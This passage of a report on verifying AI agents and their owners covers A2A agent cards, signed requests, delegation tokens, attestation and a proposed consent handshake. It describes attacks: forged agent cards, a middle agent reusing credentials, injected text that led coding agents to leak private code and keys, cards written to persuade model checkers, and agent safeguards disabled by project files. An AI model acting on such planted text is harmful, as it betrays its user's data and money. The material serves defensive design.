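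An approval rate of 97% therefore does not measure how many people would connect an impostor's agent. The messaging experiments come closer, because they tested whether people would look for an identity check before handing over something valuable. Few of the friends who had only a general warning found the check, even though the app had a screen that could confirm the other person's identity. A consent page gives Maya only a name that anyone could have typed and a web address that she has to recognise.

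## How AI agents verify their owners and each other

Agents also have to identify one another, usually without a person watching. Suppose Maya tells Skylark's agent to book a room in Lisbon for up to €400. It chooses the Alba hotel and sends a request to the hotel's booking agent, which then asks another company's payment agent to charge her card. Maya deals only with Skylark, but the booking agent will get her travel dates and the payment agent will get her money.

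### The hotel's agent card

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 for exchanges like this between companies and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that gives its name, skills, web address and login requirements. Skylark's agent can download the Alba's card from a standard location on the hotel's website and use it to decide whether to send the booking there. *Card Signing*, part of the manual for the agent-building toolkit AG2, warns that someone who substitutes a false card can redirect requests to a different server or remove the login requirement.

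The Alba can sign its card so that Skylark can detect a substitution. The Alba's software puts the card's contents into a standard order and spacing, so that the same card always produces the same bytes, and signs the result. Skylark's software puts the card it receives into the same format and checks the signature with the Alba's public key. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that A2A's software kits include this code, so developers don't have to write it.

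The card can also give the address where the key is stored. If Skylark's software fetches the key from there without checking whose address it is, an attacker can replace the card, the signature and the key together. Alice's phone accepted a false bundle of keys for the same reason. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules on which keys to trust among the protocol's security gaps.

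Even when checked with the right key, the signature shows only who published the card. The publisher writes the card's list of skills, and nothing in A2A tests whether the agent has them. Lotfi and colleagues propose that independent parties sign individual skill claims, and that agents require such a signature before sending another agent a sensitive task.

Signing agent cards is optional in A2A. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), citing the specification as it stood in early November 2026, reports that A2A recommends verifying signatures when they are present. An agent that does only this will accept a false card that has no signature.

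### Signed web requests

If the Alba has only an ordinary website, Skylark's agent has to use the same booking pages as a person. Websites usually recognise automated visitors by their network address or by the program name they report. Anyone can copy the name, and companies that rent cloud servers may share addresses with strangers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes that agents sign their requests instead.

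Each request includes a web address where Skylark publishes its public keys. The hotel's site fetches the right key from there and checks the signature. On later visits, the site can recognise Skylark by that address, even if Skylark has changed its keys.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed certain parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, the signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorized the request. The draft also excludes delegation, so the signature does not connect the request to Maya.

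Security also depends on which parts of the request the agent signs. The minimum covers the name of the hotel's site and the address of the keys, but not the page address or the contents of the request. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Until one does, someone with a copy of the agent's request for room prices could attach its signature to a booking for ten rooms. Signing the page address and the contents prevents this, but the draft leaves both optional. Most automated requests only read pages, and signing contents would delay data that agents could otherwise send at once.

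### Where the chain loses Maya

A2A authenticates each connection separately, and its messages have no field for the user's identity.

| Connection | What the receiver can verify | What the receiver has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Maya to Skylark's agent | Maya's login to the app | Whether other text the agent reads reflects her wishes |
| Skylark's agent to the Alba's | Skylark's credentials | That Maya asked for a room |
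| The Alba's agent to the payment agent | The Alba's credentials | That Skylark and Maya are involved at all |

Skylark's agent can write "for Maya" in its message, but the Alba has no other evidence that the agent is acting for her. The link to Maya disappears at the second connection, and by the third the payment agent can't identify Skylark either.

Lotfi and colleagues show how a dishonest agent in the middle could exploit this. Suppose the payment agent pauses the task because it needs Maya's permission. Its request travels back through the Alba's agent and Skylark's with no record of who made it, so Maya sees a request that seems to come from Skylark. If she obtains the necessary credential and sends it back along the chain, the Alba's agent can keep a copy and use it again. The company that issues the credential can't tell which agent asked Maya for it either.

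A second gap is that A2A ties each task to the client that created it but doesn't do the same for the conversation around the task. If another of the hotel's clients, also correctly logged in, learned the identifier of Skylark's conversation, it could add its own task and receive answers based on Maya's details.

Lotfi and colleagues found these gaps by using language models to turn the A2A specification into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions. They then searched this map for ways to break the protocol's stated security goals even when everyone follows the rules. Experts confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, 73.3% of the candidates. The analysis covers what the specification permits and doesn't measure how many A2A products add their own protections.

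### Tokens that name Maya and her agent

OAuth, the standard behind Maya's consent page, offers a partial remedy. In a procedure called token exchange, a login service issues a token that names both the principal and the agent acting for them. For the Lisbon booking, it might contain:

- Principal: Maya
- Acting agent: Skylark's booking agent
- Valid at: the Alba
- Permission: one booking, up to €400
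- Expires: in ten minutes

The Alba's software can check the login service's signature, so it no longer has to rely on Skylark's word. The token also keeps the records accurate. South warns that services often can't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. If that happened here, the hotel's records would show that Maya had made the booking herself.

The Alba's agent shouldn't forward this token to the payment agent, because the token is valid only at the Alba. The Alba's agent needs a new token that permits a single payment to the hotel and records that the authority came from Maya through Skylark. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that OAuth handles one hand-off well, but that no deployed standard verifies a chain of several hand-offs.

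Documents from later in the year do not close the gap. The version of A2A that Lotfi and colleagues analysed in September does not record the chain. Meunier and Major's draft from the same month lets one agent include another's signature in what it signs, but they warn that this does not express delegation or consent.

Several designs would fill the gap. Lotfi and colleagues want A2A to carry a signed token that lists the principal and every agent in the chain. They also want each credential to work only for its intended agent, so that an agent in the middle gains nothing by keeping a copy.

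*AIP* (2026) proposes two kinds of identity for the agents in such a chain. Long-lasting agents would have a name based on a web address, and single-task helpers would use a public key as their name. A helper's key needs no lookup, but the key alone doesn't show who started the helper. Every agent would sign its identity document with its own key, which *AIP* presents as protection even if an attacker takes over the website. But the attacker could publish a new key and sign a new document with it, and only someone who remembered the old key would notice.

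Most designs also require authority to shrink as it passes from one agent to another. In *Agent Authenticator*, an agent that delegates part of a task can't add services or actions, extend the deadline, or accept weaker protection for the keys. Software can check these rules at every step.

Narrowing each grant doesn't limit the total, however. If Skylark's agent may spend €400 and gives two helpers a limit of €400 each, they can spend €800 together without either exceeding the original limit. Some service has to keep a running total, and Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that track shared budgets this way. They also point out that a helper may keep working after the agent that started it has changed its plan, so if Maya cancels the trip, the cancellation has to reach every agent in the chain.

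### Attesting to the software

A token can identify Skylark's agent without showing what program is using the agent's key. Attestation provides evidence of which program is running. As a cloud server loads the agent's software, its hardware computes a hash of the code and signs it. Skylark can have the key released only if the hash matches that of a version it has approved, so an altered copy never gets the key.

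*Agent Authenticator* defines four levels of protection, so that a payment company doesn't have to understand each manufacturer's evidence. The first level uses an ordinary software key, the second uses the operating system's key store, and the third uses a dedicated security chip. At the fourth, the hardware also isolates the agent's code and measures the software that runs it. A payment agent might accept small charges at any level but require the third or fourth for large ones.

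Even the highest level leaves much uncertain about an agent. The payment company still needs someone it trusts to tell it which hash is correct. If Skylark's program sends its questions to an AI model on another company's servers, the hash covers the program but not the model. An email the agent reads after starting up can also change its behaviour without changing the hash.

Many companies already give running programs short-lived certificates after checking where and how they run. Otsuka and colleagues consider this the most mature part of agent identity. A draft standard that Sheffer (2026) announced in April would sign individual requests with the same kind of identity, so the protection would last even when servers along the way decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic.

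### How many systems use these checks

*Agent Authenticator* cites a survey of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which connect agents to tools. Of these servers, 53% relied on static keys, which work for anyone who holds them until they are replaced, and 8.5% used OAuth. The security company Astrix published the survey, *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), along with a free tool for managing such keys.

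Skverer's team downloaded the introductory README file from 5,205 code repositories and had a language model classify the credentials each file mentioned, but did not test any servers. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real servers, so the percentages probably describe fewer than 4,000 servers. The model also couldn't identify the kind of credential that 26.4% of the servers used. If all of those used OAuth, OAuth's share would be about 35% instead of 8.5%.

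Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contacted servers directly for *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. Of the 7,973 that responded, 40.55% had no authentication, 29% used static keys and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from an internal company system. Skverer's sample includes tools that run on the user's own computer, which may explain some of the difference in OAuth use between the two studies.

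Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found that 91.8% of 414 servers tested in July 2026 lacked OAuth. Some of these may have used static keys instead. Open servers are also easier to test than locked ones, so the sample may overrepresent them. The population also changes quickly. Of the servers Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

Static keys persist partly because some of the services behind the tools don't support OAuth, so the tools have to ask users for a key (Trail of Bits, *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, 2025).

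These figures all describe how servers check their callers, but agents have less help in checking servers. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) reports that 99.4% of more than 1,900 MCP servers had no message signing or other cryptographic proof of identity, and concludes that agents can't verify that a server is the one it claims to be. That conclusion is too broad for servers with an HTTPS address, because the site's certificate still ties the connection to that address. The certificate does not, however, protect a message that one agent passes on to another.

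Public use of A2A is still rare. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid agent cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. The count would miss cards in private registries or company networks. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities.

### Models that read false claims

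Skylark's agent uses a language model to interpret what it reads. Maya's request, the Alba's card and a stranger's email all reach the model as text, and any of them can contain the words "Maya has approved this".

*Agent Authenticator* describes two incidents in which coding agents acted on a stranger's text. In 2025, a post in a public software project led an agent to read its owner's private projects and publish their contents. In 2026, the title of a proposed code change caused several agents to leak secret keys. The attackers did not need to log in as the owners, because the agents already had the owners' access. These incidents show that such attacks can succeed, but not how often.

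Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured success rates on a related task, judging whether an agent card is trustworthy. They took 60 genuine cards and made ten altered versions of each. Some alterations exaggerated an agent's quality or gave it skills that didn't fit its purpose. Others were meant to persuade the model checking the card to approve it. Nine models judged all the cards, and the table gives results for six of them.

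| Model | Altered cards caught | Caught when the text targeted the checker | Genuine cards wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 97% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 92% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 88% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 64.2% | 48% | 26.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 20% | 5.0% |

The third column, which covers cards aimed at the checker, is the closest measure of whether text can persuade a model to skip a check. Mistral Nemo, a small model that people can run on their own computers, missed 80% of these cards. But it missed two-thirds of all the altered cards, so much of its failure here is due to general weakness rather than persuasion. Six of the nine models did worse on these cards than on altered cards overall, two did about the same and one did better. With only 60 cards aimed at the checker, the smaller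 gaps may be due to chance.

On a second set of 260 invented cards, the catch rate ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo to 92.3% for GPT-5.5. An attacker can also keep sending false cards, as with repeated login prompts. If each false card had an independent 3% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 would get through 46% of the time.

The models also judged the 310 cards found online, which two people had labelled by hand, marking 28 as suspicious or malicious. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 282. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also about 129 of the others, so an agent that relied on it would reject nearly half of the good cards.

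A working agent may do worse than these rates. The models had only one task and were told to look for deception, while Skylark's agent also has to find a room. The labels were also based only on the text of each card, so a plausible lie, such as a fake hotel's claim that it takes bookings, would look harmless to both people and models.

### Moving the check outside the model

People often miss a small difference between two long codes, but an ordinary program compares keys exactly and is as reliable on the ten-thousandth comparison as on the first. No text in Alba's card can make it accept a bad signature. This is a strong argument for having ordinary code, rather than the model, check signatures, expiry dates and spending limits.

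*Agent Authenticator* proposes that the software around the model read the other party's address from the live connection, as a browser does for a passkey, while a separate program holds the keys. If a false email persuades the model to book at an impostor's site, the login fails because the program has no key for that address. No full version has been built yet, so the protection is still theoretical.

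The code also has to run where the model can't bypass it. If the model controls when a check runs, an attacker only has to get it to skip the check. *Agent Authenticator* cites coding agents whose safeguards ran inside the agent, where files in a software project could disable them.

Authentication checks in ordinary code can also be flawed. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers that used OAuth and found 325 authentication flaws, with at least one in every server. Many could expose private data or let an attacker take over an account. Moving a check out of the model therefore helps only if programmers get the code right, but once they fix a flaw, an attacker can't bring it back with clever wording.

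The larger limit is that a bad request can carry correct credentials. Suppose the Alba's website contains a hidden instruction for agents to choose a €395 room above the nightclub, and Skylark's agent books it. Every check succeeds because the hotel is genuine, the token names Maya, the software is the approved version and the price is below €400.

Zhou and Zhang argue that what an agent reads may inform its decisions but must not give it new authority. Code can enforce the ban on new authority, so the hidden text can't raise Maya's limit to €900, but the text can still influence how the agent spends the €400 it already has. Code could also reject a room in the wrong city or on the wrong dates, because Maya specified both. She never thought to mention the nightclub, so only the model's judgement, or her own, could catch that mistake.

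## Designing a handshake for granting authority to an AI agent

Users will tap through much of what an agent shows them, so a handshake has to keep them safe even when they aren't thinking about security. Karlof, Tygar and Wagner (2009) called a ceremony with this property "conditioned-safe" in *Conditioned-safe ceremonies and a user study of an application to web authentication*. People form habits from any ceremony they repeat, and a conditioned-safe ceremony is designed so that the habit they form is a safe one.

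The design draws on research into human error. It combines a forced step with defence in depth, which means that an attack that gets past one safeguard must still get past another. It also uses people's tendency to follow simple rules, such as "when this page appears, I answer the question", without reasoning through each case.

### Making the habitual click the safe one

Some banks' websites recognised a customer's computer by a file stored on it, so a thief who had only her password could not log in from elsewhere. Karlof and colleagues worked on how the bank should decide whether to register a new computer when she bought one. Many banks asked a personal question, such as the name of her favourite teacher. The alternative was to email her a link that worked once and registered the computer she opened it on.

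Karlof, Tygar and Wagner explain in *A User Study Design for Comparing the Security of Registration Protocols* why the emailed link should be safer. A false bank page can ask for the teacher's name and pass the answer to the real bank. A customer who answers does exactly what she would do in a genuine registration, so her habit helps the attacker. To steal a link, the attacker has to persuade her to do something unfamiliar, such as forwarding the email. If she clicks the link as usual, no one else can use it afterward.

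Whether clicking the link is safe depends on which computer the click registers. If the link approved whichever computer had made the request, as many login prompts do, a user who clicked out of habit would let in an attacker who had made the request.

To test the links under realistic conditions, the researchers planned to hide the study's purpose by telling participants that it measured how well people predict which films will earn the most. Participants would log in from their own computers over seven days and earn $20 plus up to $3 for each prediction, with the winnings apparently held in their accounts. The first login after the fifth prediction would lead to an attack. One group would see a page asking for the answers to their personal questions. Four other groups would see a page claiming that the registration system had problems and telling them not to click the emailed link. Two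 of these groups would have to paste the link into a box, and the other two would have to forward the email. One group in each pair would have seen warnings against doing so.

In the finished study of 200 participants, email registration was significantly more secure than the personal questions. The researchers tested only attempts to trick people, because ethical rules kept them from installing malware or breaking into inboxes. An emailed link would also be a poor choice for Maya, since Skylark's agent reads her mail. But the same principle applies to her handshake. Her quickest tap should grant little authority, and an attack should succeed only if she does something unusual.

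### Five proposals and what they ask of a person

Most current proposals for agents replace repeated approval prompts with a mandate that the person signs in advance. In the *Agent Authenticator* design, Maya would read a plain-language version on her phone and sign it with her passkey. The mandate names the agent's key, the services and actions the agent may use, the expiry date, and the actions that need her fresh approval. Existing passkeys would work unchanged, because they would sign a hash of the mandate in place of the random number a website normally sends. But the usual passkey prompt shows the site's name and not the mandate's text, so Maya has to trust the program that displays the mandate.

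Before the agent does anything on the fresh-approval list, Maya's phone shows a summary of the action, and her signature covers that action alone. Nobody could reuse her approval of a €380 room to book a different one.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent is buying, and a linked payment mandate, which covers the money. Both can serve as evidence in a dispute. Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate records the person's limits, such as a budget and the cards the agent may use, before there is a specific purchase. A closed mandate covers one finalised purchase. The person can authorise the closed mandate themselves if they are at the checkout, but if they are away, the agent must stay within the limits of the open one.

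*AITH* (Chen, 2026) also has the person sign once, with a signature designed to withstand quantum computers. Software then checks each action against fixed limits, a maximum rate and a list of reasons to consult a human. If the person withdraws the authority, the system propagates the withdrawal within a second. In a simulation of 100,000 operations, the agent carried out 79.5% alone, the software blocked 14.4%, and 6.1% went to a human. At that rate, a programmer who now sees 50 prompts a day would see about three, but the share in practice could be very different because it depends on what the agent is doing.

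The company ChainIT draws a similar line between when an agent acts alone and when it asks. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Authority Protocol, which lets an agent pay without human involvement inside its limits. A new payee, a changed destination, a larger amount or an irreversible payment requires biometric approval of the exact transaction. The protocol also sets money aside from the budget before each payment, so two helpers can't both spend the same €400. These triggers suit a company that pays the same suppliers every month, but Maya would end up approving almost every booking because nearly every hotel she stays in is a new payee.

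*Peer-to-Peer Presence Verification for Relationship-Bound Authorization* (Rodriguez, 2026), an IETF draft, describes a method that starts with two people meeting in person, when their phones exchange keys kept in secure hardware. Later, either phone can challenge the other, whose owner has 60 seconds to respond with a fingerprint or PIN. Unlocking the phone also authorises a session, which lasts an hour by default, though Rodriguez suggests five minutes for financial transactions. Maya could use this to get her husband's approval for an expensive family holiday, but it does not help her connect to Skylark, because she can't meet a program in a data centre. The draft also leaves out revocation and recovery, and Rodriguez makes no claim that a response proves the person acted voluntarily.

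| Proposal | What the person does | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Authenticator* | Signs a mandate with a passkey and approves listed actions one at a time | A design with no full version |
| AP2 | Sets limits in advance or authorises one finished purchase | A specification with sample flows |
| Blackburn and colleagues | Gives biometric approval for payments outside the limits | A company's description of its architecture |
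| Chen | Signs one certificate and answers the questions the software passes on | A reference implementation and a simulation |
| Rodriguez | Meets the other person once, then unlocks a phone for sessions and challenges | An experimental draft, whose April version expired in October 2026 |

No known study tests any of the five with ordinary users. Chen used a proof-checking program to prove five security properties, but these concern the protocol, not whether Maya understands what she signs. *Agent Authenticator* leaves the question of whether people read its prompts carefully to future user studies. The head of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that nobody has yet settled how to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction.

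The film-prediction study would be a good model for testing these designs. Researchers could give people a real agent and real money on their own phones, let them approve several ordinary requests over a week, and only then introduce an impostor. A short laboratory session would not capture the habits that the design is supposed to make safe.

### An overview of Maya's handshake

The handshake below combines parts of these proposals with the findings on how people behave. Nobody has built or tested it. Maya uses a wallet, an app on her phone that holds her passkey and her mandates. Her mail provider and card company enforce the limits, so an impostor's software can't leave them out.

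The wallet has to be separate from the agent. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) argue in *I-HITL* that an approval proves a person's consent only if it passes through something the agent cannot reach. Maya's approvals therefore go through the wallet on her phone and never through her inbox.

| Step | What Maya does | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Check the key and the operator | Confirms that this is the company she wants | If a check gives no answer, the wallet tries again later and grants nothing. If the key is wrong, it stops and offers no way round |
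| Copy a short code | Types six digits, only for a nearby agent that no directory lists | A wrong code ends the attempt. After three, the wallet waits an hour |
| Sign the mandate | Reads the limits and unlocks her passkey | The agent gets no access |
| Approve an exception | Answers a question about one action | The action does not take place |

### Checking the key and the operator

Maya opens the wallet and searches for Skylark. The wallet looks up the key listed for skylark.example in a public log and sends the agent a random number to sign with that key. The wallet takes the web address from the live connection and ignores any name the agent gives itself. It also looks for a certificate that ties the address to Skylark's registered company. For an agent that will handle payments, the log entry must be at least a week old, so the real Skylark has time to spot a false entry.

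Software does this work because people often accept false codes, especially when they have to switch between apps to compare them.

Software can't tell which company Maya has in mind, so an impostor at skylark-trips.example could pass every check under that name. The wallet could therefore show her something she is more likely to remember than a web address. Her card company has a record of whom she has paid, so the screen could include the line "You paid this company €312 in March". For an impostor, the line would be "You have never paid this company". Because that line would also appear for every honest company she is using for the first time, it is a reason to start with a small limit rather than to refuse.

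The wallet responds differently when the log doesn't answer than when the log contradicts the agent's key. A log may be offline for harmless reasons, and if the wallet hinted at an attack each time, Maya would soon ignore the warning. If the key contradicts the log, the wallet stops, reports the conflict to Skylark and the log's auditors, and offers no "Continue anyway" button. In the Vienna experiment, some students accepted a changed key without reading it, and others blamed the mismatch on a fault in the app. Without an override, a mistake in Skylark's records would lock out its customers, but Skylark can fix the mistake.

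### Copying a code when there is no directory

Suppose Maya also runs a personal agent that no public log lists on a computer at home. The computer displays six random digits, and she types them into the wallet. The two devices then check the digits in rounds, as Bluetooth's passkey entry does, so an attacker has one chance in a million and both devices get the result.

Having to type the code prevents Maya from tapping "They match" without looking, but it doesn't stop device-linking scams, whose victims also copied their codes correctly. The wallet therefore uses Bluetooth to confirm that the computer displaying the code is in the same room. It also shows a warning: "Type the number on the screen of the computer you are connecting. If someone sent you this number, stop." The warning is the weaker protection, because people may type the number without reading the warning.

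The wallet pauses after three attempts, which give an attacker a three-in-a-million chance of success. A guesthouse too small to appear in any directory could show the code on a tablet at its front desk. An unlisted agent in a distant data centre can't pass the distance check, so in the strict version of this design it may answer questions about prices but not spend money.

### Signing a mandate that is safe to skim

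The wallet now displays what Maya is about to grant:

- Skylark Travel (skylark.example) may act for you until 30 June.
- It may read mail from airlines, railways and hotels.
- It may spend up to €400 on one booking and €1,200 in total.
- It may give another company's agent a single booking to complete, within these limits.
- It must ask you before it goes over a limit or sends anyone your passport.

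She signs with her passkey. The card company receives the lines about money, and the mail provider receives the line about mail. Mail providers may have to add finer permissions, because a provider that offers programs access to either the whole inbox or none of it can't enforce that line.

The wallet chooses the starting limits, and the agent can't suggest higher ones. To raise a limit, Maya has to type the new amount. This applies the lesson of the emailed link. If she signs without reading, as many people will, she grants only small, temporary authority, and an impostor who wants €5,000 has to persuade her to take the unfamiliar step of raising the limit. The design can't rely on careful reading, since few Android users paid attention to lists of permissions. But it can encourage careful reading by summarising the whole job in one place, because Claude Code's users seem to pay more attention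 to plans than to individual commands.

Maya can cancel the mandate with one button. Cancelling has to do more than invalidate the agent's current token. South recommends that when an organisation retires an agent, the removal reach every system the agent was connected to. For Maya, this means the wallet notifies the card company, the mail provider and Skylark, and Skylark has to stop any helpers it has started. If the mandate expires instead, the card company refuses new payments and existing bookings stand.

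Losing the phone is the hardest case. If setting up a replacement required only an emailed code, that would bring back the weakness the wallet was supposed to avoid. The card company could freeze all mandates and restore them after the identity check it uses for a lost card. Maya might be without her agent for a few days, but she could still book a hotel herself.

### Asking again only when something important changes

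After this, the wallet prompts Maya only for exceptions. If a strike cancels her flight home, she might see: "Pay €620 for the 21:10 from Lisbon tonight? Your limit is €400. No refund." She approves with her passkey, and the signature covers that flight at that price.

The request goes from the card company to her phone, so she doesn't depend on the agent's description of what it is buying. South describes an existing standard, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, that sends a request to the user's own device and lets the agent carry on with other tasks until the answer arrives.

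If Maya doesn't answer a request, it is always denied, so she has less reason to believe a scammer who says, as the fake Signal support staff did, that a request will go through unless she replies. The wallet also accepts at most three requests a day from one agent. If Maya had a 1% chance of carelessly approving any one request, three requests would give an attacker about a 3% chance of getting an approval.

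Maya is asked a new question when the agent's operator changes or when there is a request for more powers. She isn't asked about a routine key change, provided the old key signs the new one and the log records it. If she were asked about every new key, she would learn to dismiss the question even when the agent had a new owner. If Skylark has lost its old key, the agent can't make payments until the new key's log entry is a week old.

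A new AI model behind the agent is harder to classify. It may behave differently, but Maya has no way to judge whether it is better or worse, so asking her about it would only add another prompt. The design leaves the choice of model to Skylark and relies on the spending limit to contain any damage.

These rules keep questions rare because people answer them poorly when they are frequent. But Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, so Maya's approval of an exception should count as a last safeguard, and the card company should still run its usual fraud checks.

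### What the hotel's agent checks

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) lists three things that an outsider should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that it has permission for what it wants to do. Suppose Skylark's agent asks the Alba's for a €380 room. It sends a signed request and a token that Maya's card company has issued for this booking. The Alba's software checks that:

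1. The request's signature fits the key that the log lists for Skylark, and covers the dates, the room and the price.
2. The card company signed the token, which names Skylark's agent as the one acting for Maya and the Alba as the only place it works.
3. The token has not expired, and the card company has not withdrawn it.
4. The booking stays within the token's limits.
5. If the booking needed Maya's fresh approval, her signature covers this exact booking.

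The Alba doesn't need to see the rest of her mandate, such as her total budget. Before the hotel confirms the room, the card company sets aside €380 of her €1,200. Blackburn and colleagues propose this precaution against simultaneous payments.

*Agent Authenticator* adds a check for stolen keys. Each request from an agent to a given service carries a counter that must go up every time. If a thief has copied the key, the thief and the real agent will eventually use the same number, and the service then cancels the credential.

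If a check fails, the Alba's software books nothing and reports which one. Skylark's agent can replace an expired token by asking the card company for another, but it can't ask Maya for a missing approval, either directly or through the Alba. The card company sends that request directly to her wallet, so an agent in the middle of the chain never handles a credential it could keep.

### What a spending limit is worth

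A simple formula shows how much each part of the handshake contributes:

expected loss = chance of attack × chance of acceptance × spending limit.

The chance of acceptance is the chance that Maya connects an impostor's agent if she meets one, and the formula assumes that the impostor then spends everything it can. The figures in the table are invented and assume that one user in 1,000 meets an impostor each year, that 30% of those users would accept it on an ordinary consent page and 5% with the handshake, and that Maya's card allows €5,000 of spending.

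| Check | Spending limit | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consent page | €5,000 | €1.50 |
| Ordinary consent page | €1,200 | €0.36 |
| Handshake | €5,000 | €0.25 |
| Handshake | €1,200 | €0.06 |
| Handshake | €600 | €0.03 |

The better check and the limit each remove most of the loss, and together they remove 96% of it.

A longer code would add little protection for Maya's home agent. The assumed 5% comes from people whom an attacker deceives, and they would type eight digits as readily as six. Eight digits would cut the chance of a lucky guess from one in a million to one in 100 million, but with a €1,200 limit, that would save only about a ten-thousandth of a cent a year. Halving the limit would save three cents. Code length matters only when the code is very short. With two digits, guessing would add about one percentage point to the 5%.

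Neither change is worth making on these figures. If Maya values her time at €20 an hour, the second it takes to type two more digits costs thousands of times what it saves. If she makes 12 bookings a year at €300 each, she signs three mandates a year with a €1,200 limit and six with a €600 limit. At a minute each, the three extra mandates cost her €1 of time and save three cents. The lower limit would break even only if about one user in 30 met an impostor each year. However, an average understates the harm to someone who could not afford to lose €1,200 at once, and that person has good reason to choose a lower limit.

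By the same calculation, moving from the worst row of the table to the €1,200 handshake saves €1.44 a year, which is worth about four minutes of Maya's time. Applied to agents, Herley's rule means the handshake is worthwhile only if it takes her less time than that each year, and signing three mandates takes most of it. If impostors were a tenth as common, the handshake would be worth only 26 seconds of her time a year.

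The formula covers only losses from impostors. A spending limit also caps the loss when the genuine agent makes a mistake or follows a hidden instruction on a hotel's website, while a code of any length helps with neither.

This calculation also includes only money spent. Suppose an impostor who could read all of Maya's mail would do her €2,000 of harm on top of the spending. With the handshake and a €1,200 spending limit, her expected loss rises from €0.06 to €0.16. Halving the limit reduces it to €0.13, while letting the agent read only travel mail reduces it to €0.07 if that cuts the harm from €2,000 to €200. The permission to read mail may therefore deserve more attention than the spending limit.

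### If the steps drive people away

A forced step protects only the people who complete it. Nearly half of the people who began Dechand and colleagues' paid comparison task gave up, though that task involved over 40 comparisons and Maya would face one short ceremony. Some people who abandon the handshake will do without the agent, and others will type their card number into its app, where the only spending limit is the card's own.

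Suppose that of 100 users, 80 complete the handshake, ten give up on agents and ten type in a card number instead. At the rates in the table, the 80 together lose an expected €4.80 a year, and the ten who type in a card number lose €15. About three-quarters of the remaining loss comes from people who bypassed the handshake, so making it quicker could prevent more harm than making it stricter.

The simplest way to get fewer people to abandon the handshake is to postpone it. Maya can ask Skylark's agent about flights and prices without granting it any authority. She needs a mandate only when she wants to book, and by then she has a reason to finish the handshake. Card companies could also give agents a separate kind of payment that works only with a mandate, and treat an ordinary card number coming from an agent as suspicious. This would prevent agents from using ordinary card numbers to bypass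 the limits, but an agent that fills in a website's payment form can be hard to distinguish from a person.

### If narrow mandates bring more questions

Every restriction means the agent has to ask for permission in some cases. South expects people to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply, and notes that approving everything in advance conflicts with the principle of giving a program only the access it needs.

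The conflict is less severe for Maya than for a programmer, because her agent does few things that matter. If two of her 12 bookings exceed €400 and one hotel asks for her passport, she answers three questions a year and signs three mandates. With ten such agents, she would deal with about one request a week, a rate at which she could still pay attention.

Software can also ask fewer questions by blocking actions without asking, and in Chen's simulation it blocked more than twice as many operations as it sent to a human. This works for actions Maya would never want, such as buying gift cards, but silently refusing to book the last seat home during a strike could harm her more than many unnecessary prompts would. The mandate should therefore set strict limits on the kind of action and looser limits on the amount, so that it rules out most of what an impostor wants and seldom interrupts an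 ordinary trip.

### If directories gain too much power

Maya doesn't have to check keys herself because the handshake relies on a public log and a certificate. Whoever runs the log or issues the certificate can charge for a listing, turn away small companies, or remove a company under political pressure. The log's auditors can expose a false key, but they can't force the operator to list an honest business.

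Some designs avoid a directory. *HDP* (2026) lets any agent verify a chain of delegation offline, using only the session's identifier and the public key of whoever issued the original authorisation. But if the agent has never dealt with the issuer, someone has to vouch for that key. Rodriguez's draft replaces the directory with a meeting in person, so it works only for people who can meet.

Evidence from secure hardware only moves some of the dependence to the companies that make phones and chips or run data centres, as *Agent Authenticator* acknowledges. The same evidence can also let different services recognise the same agent and combine what they know about its owner.

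With several directories, each would have less control, as long as wallets accepted them all and used web addresses as names, so that a company could move its listing. The opposite danger is that every payment company builds its own system. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, warns of incompatible models for AI payments, each with its own meaning and level of security. Maya would then have to learn several ceremonies, and an attacker could target the weakest.

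The rule against spending by distant, unlisted agents adds to the directories' power, because a company without a listing can't sell to Maya through its agent. A wallet could instead allow such agents to spend up to €50, but impostors would be far more common among them. If one user in 20 met an impostor and 30% of those users accepted it, the expected loss would be €0.75 a year, more than ten times the figure for a listed agent with a limit of €1,200. Maya might accept that risk to book a mountain hut that no directory lists. The wallet could keep the allowance off by default and let her turn it on for each agent.
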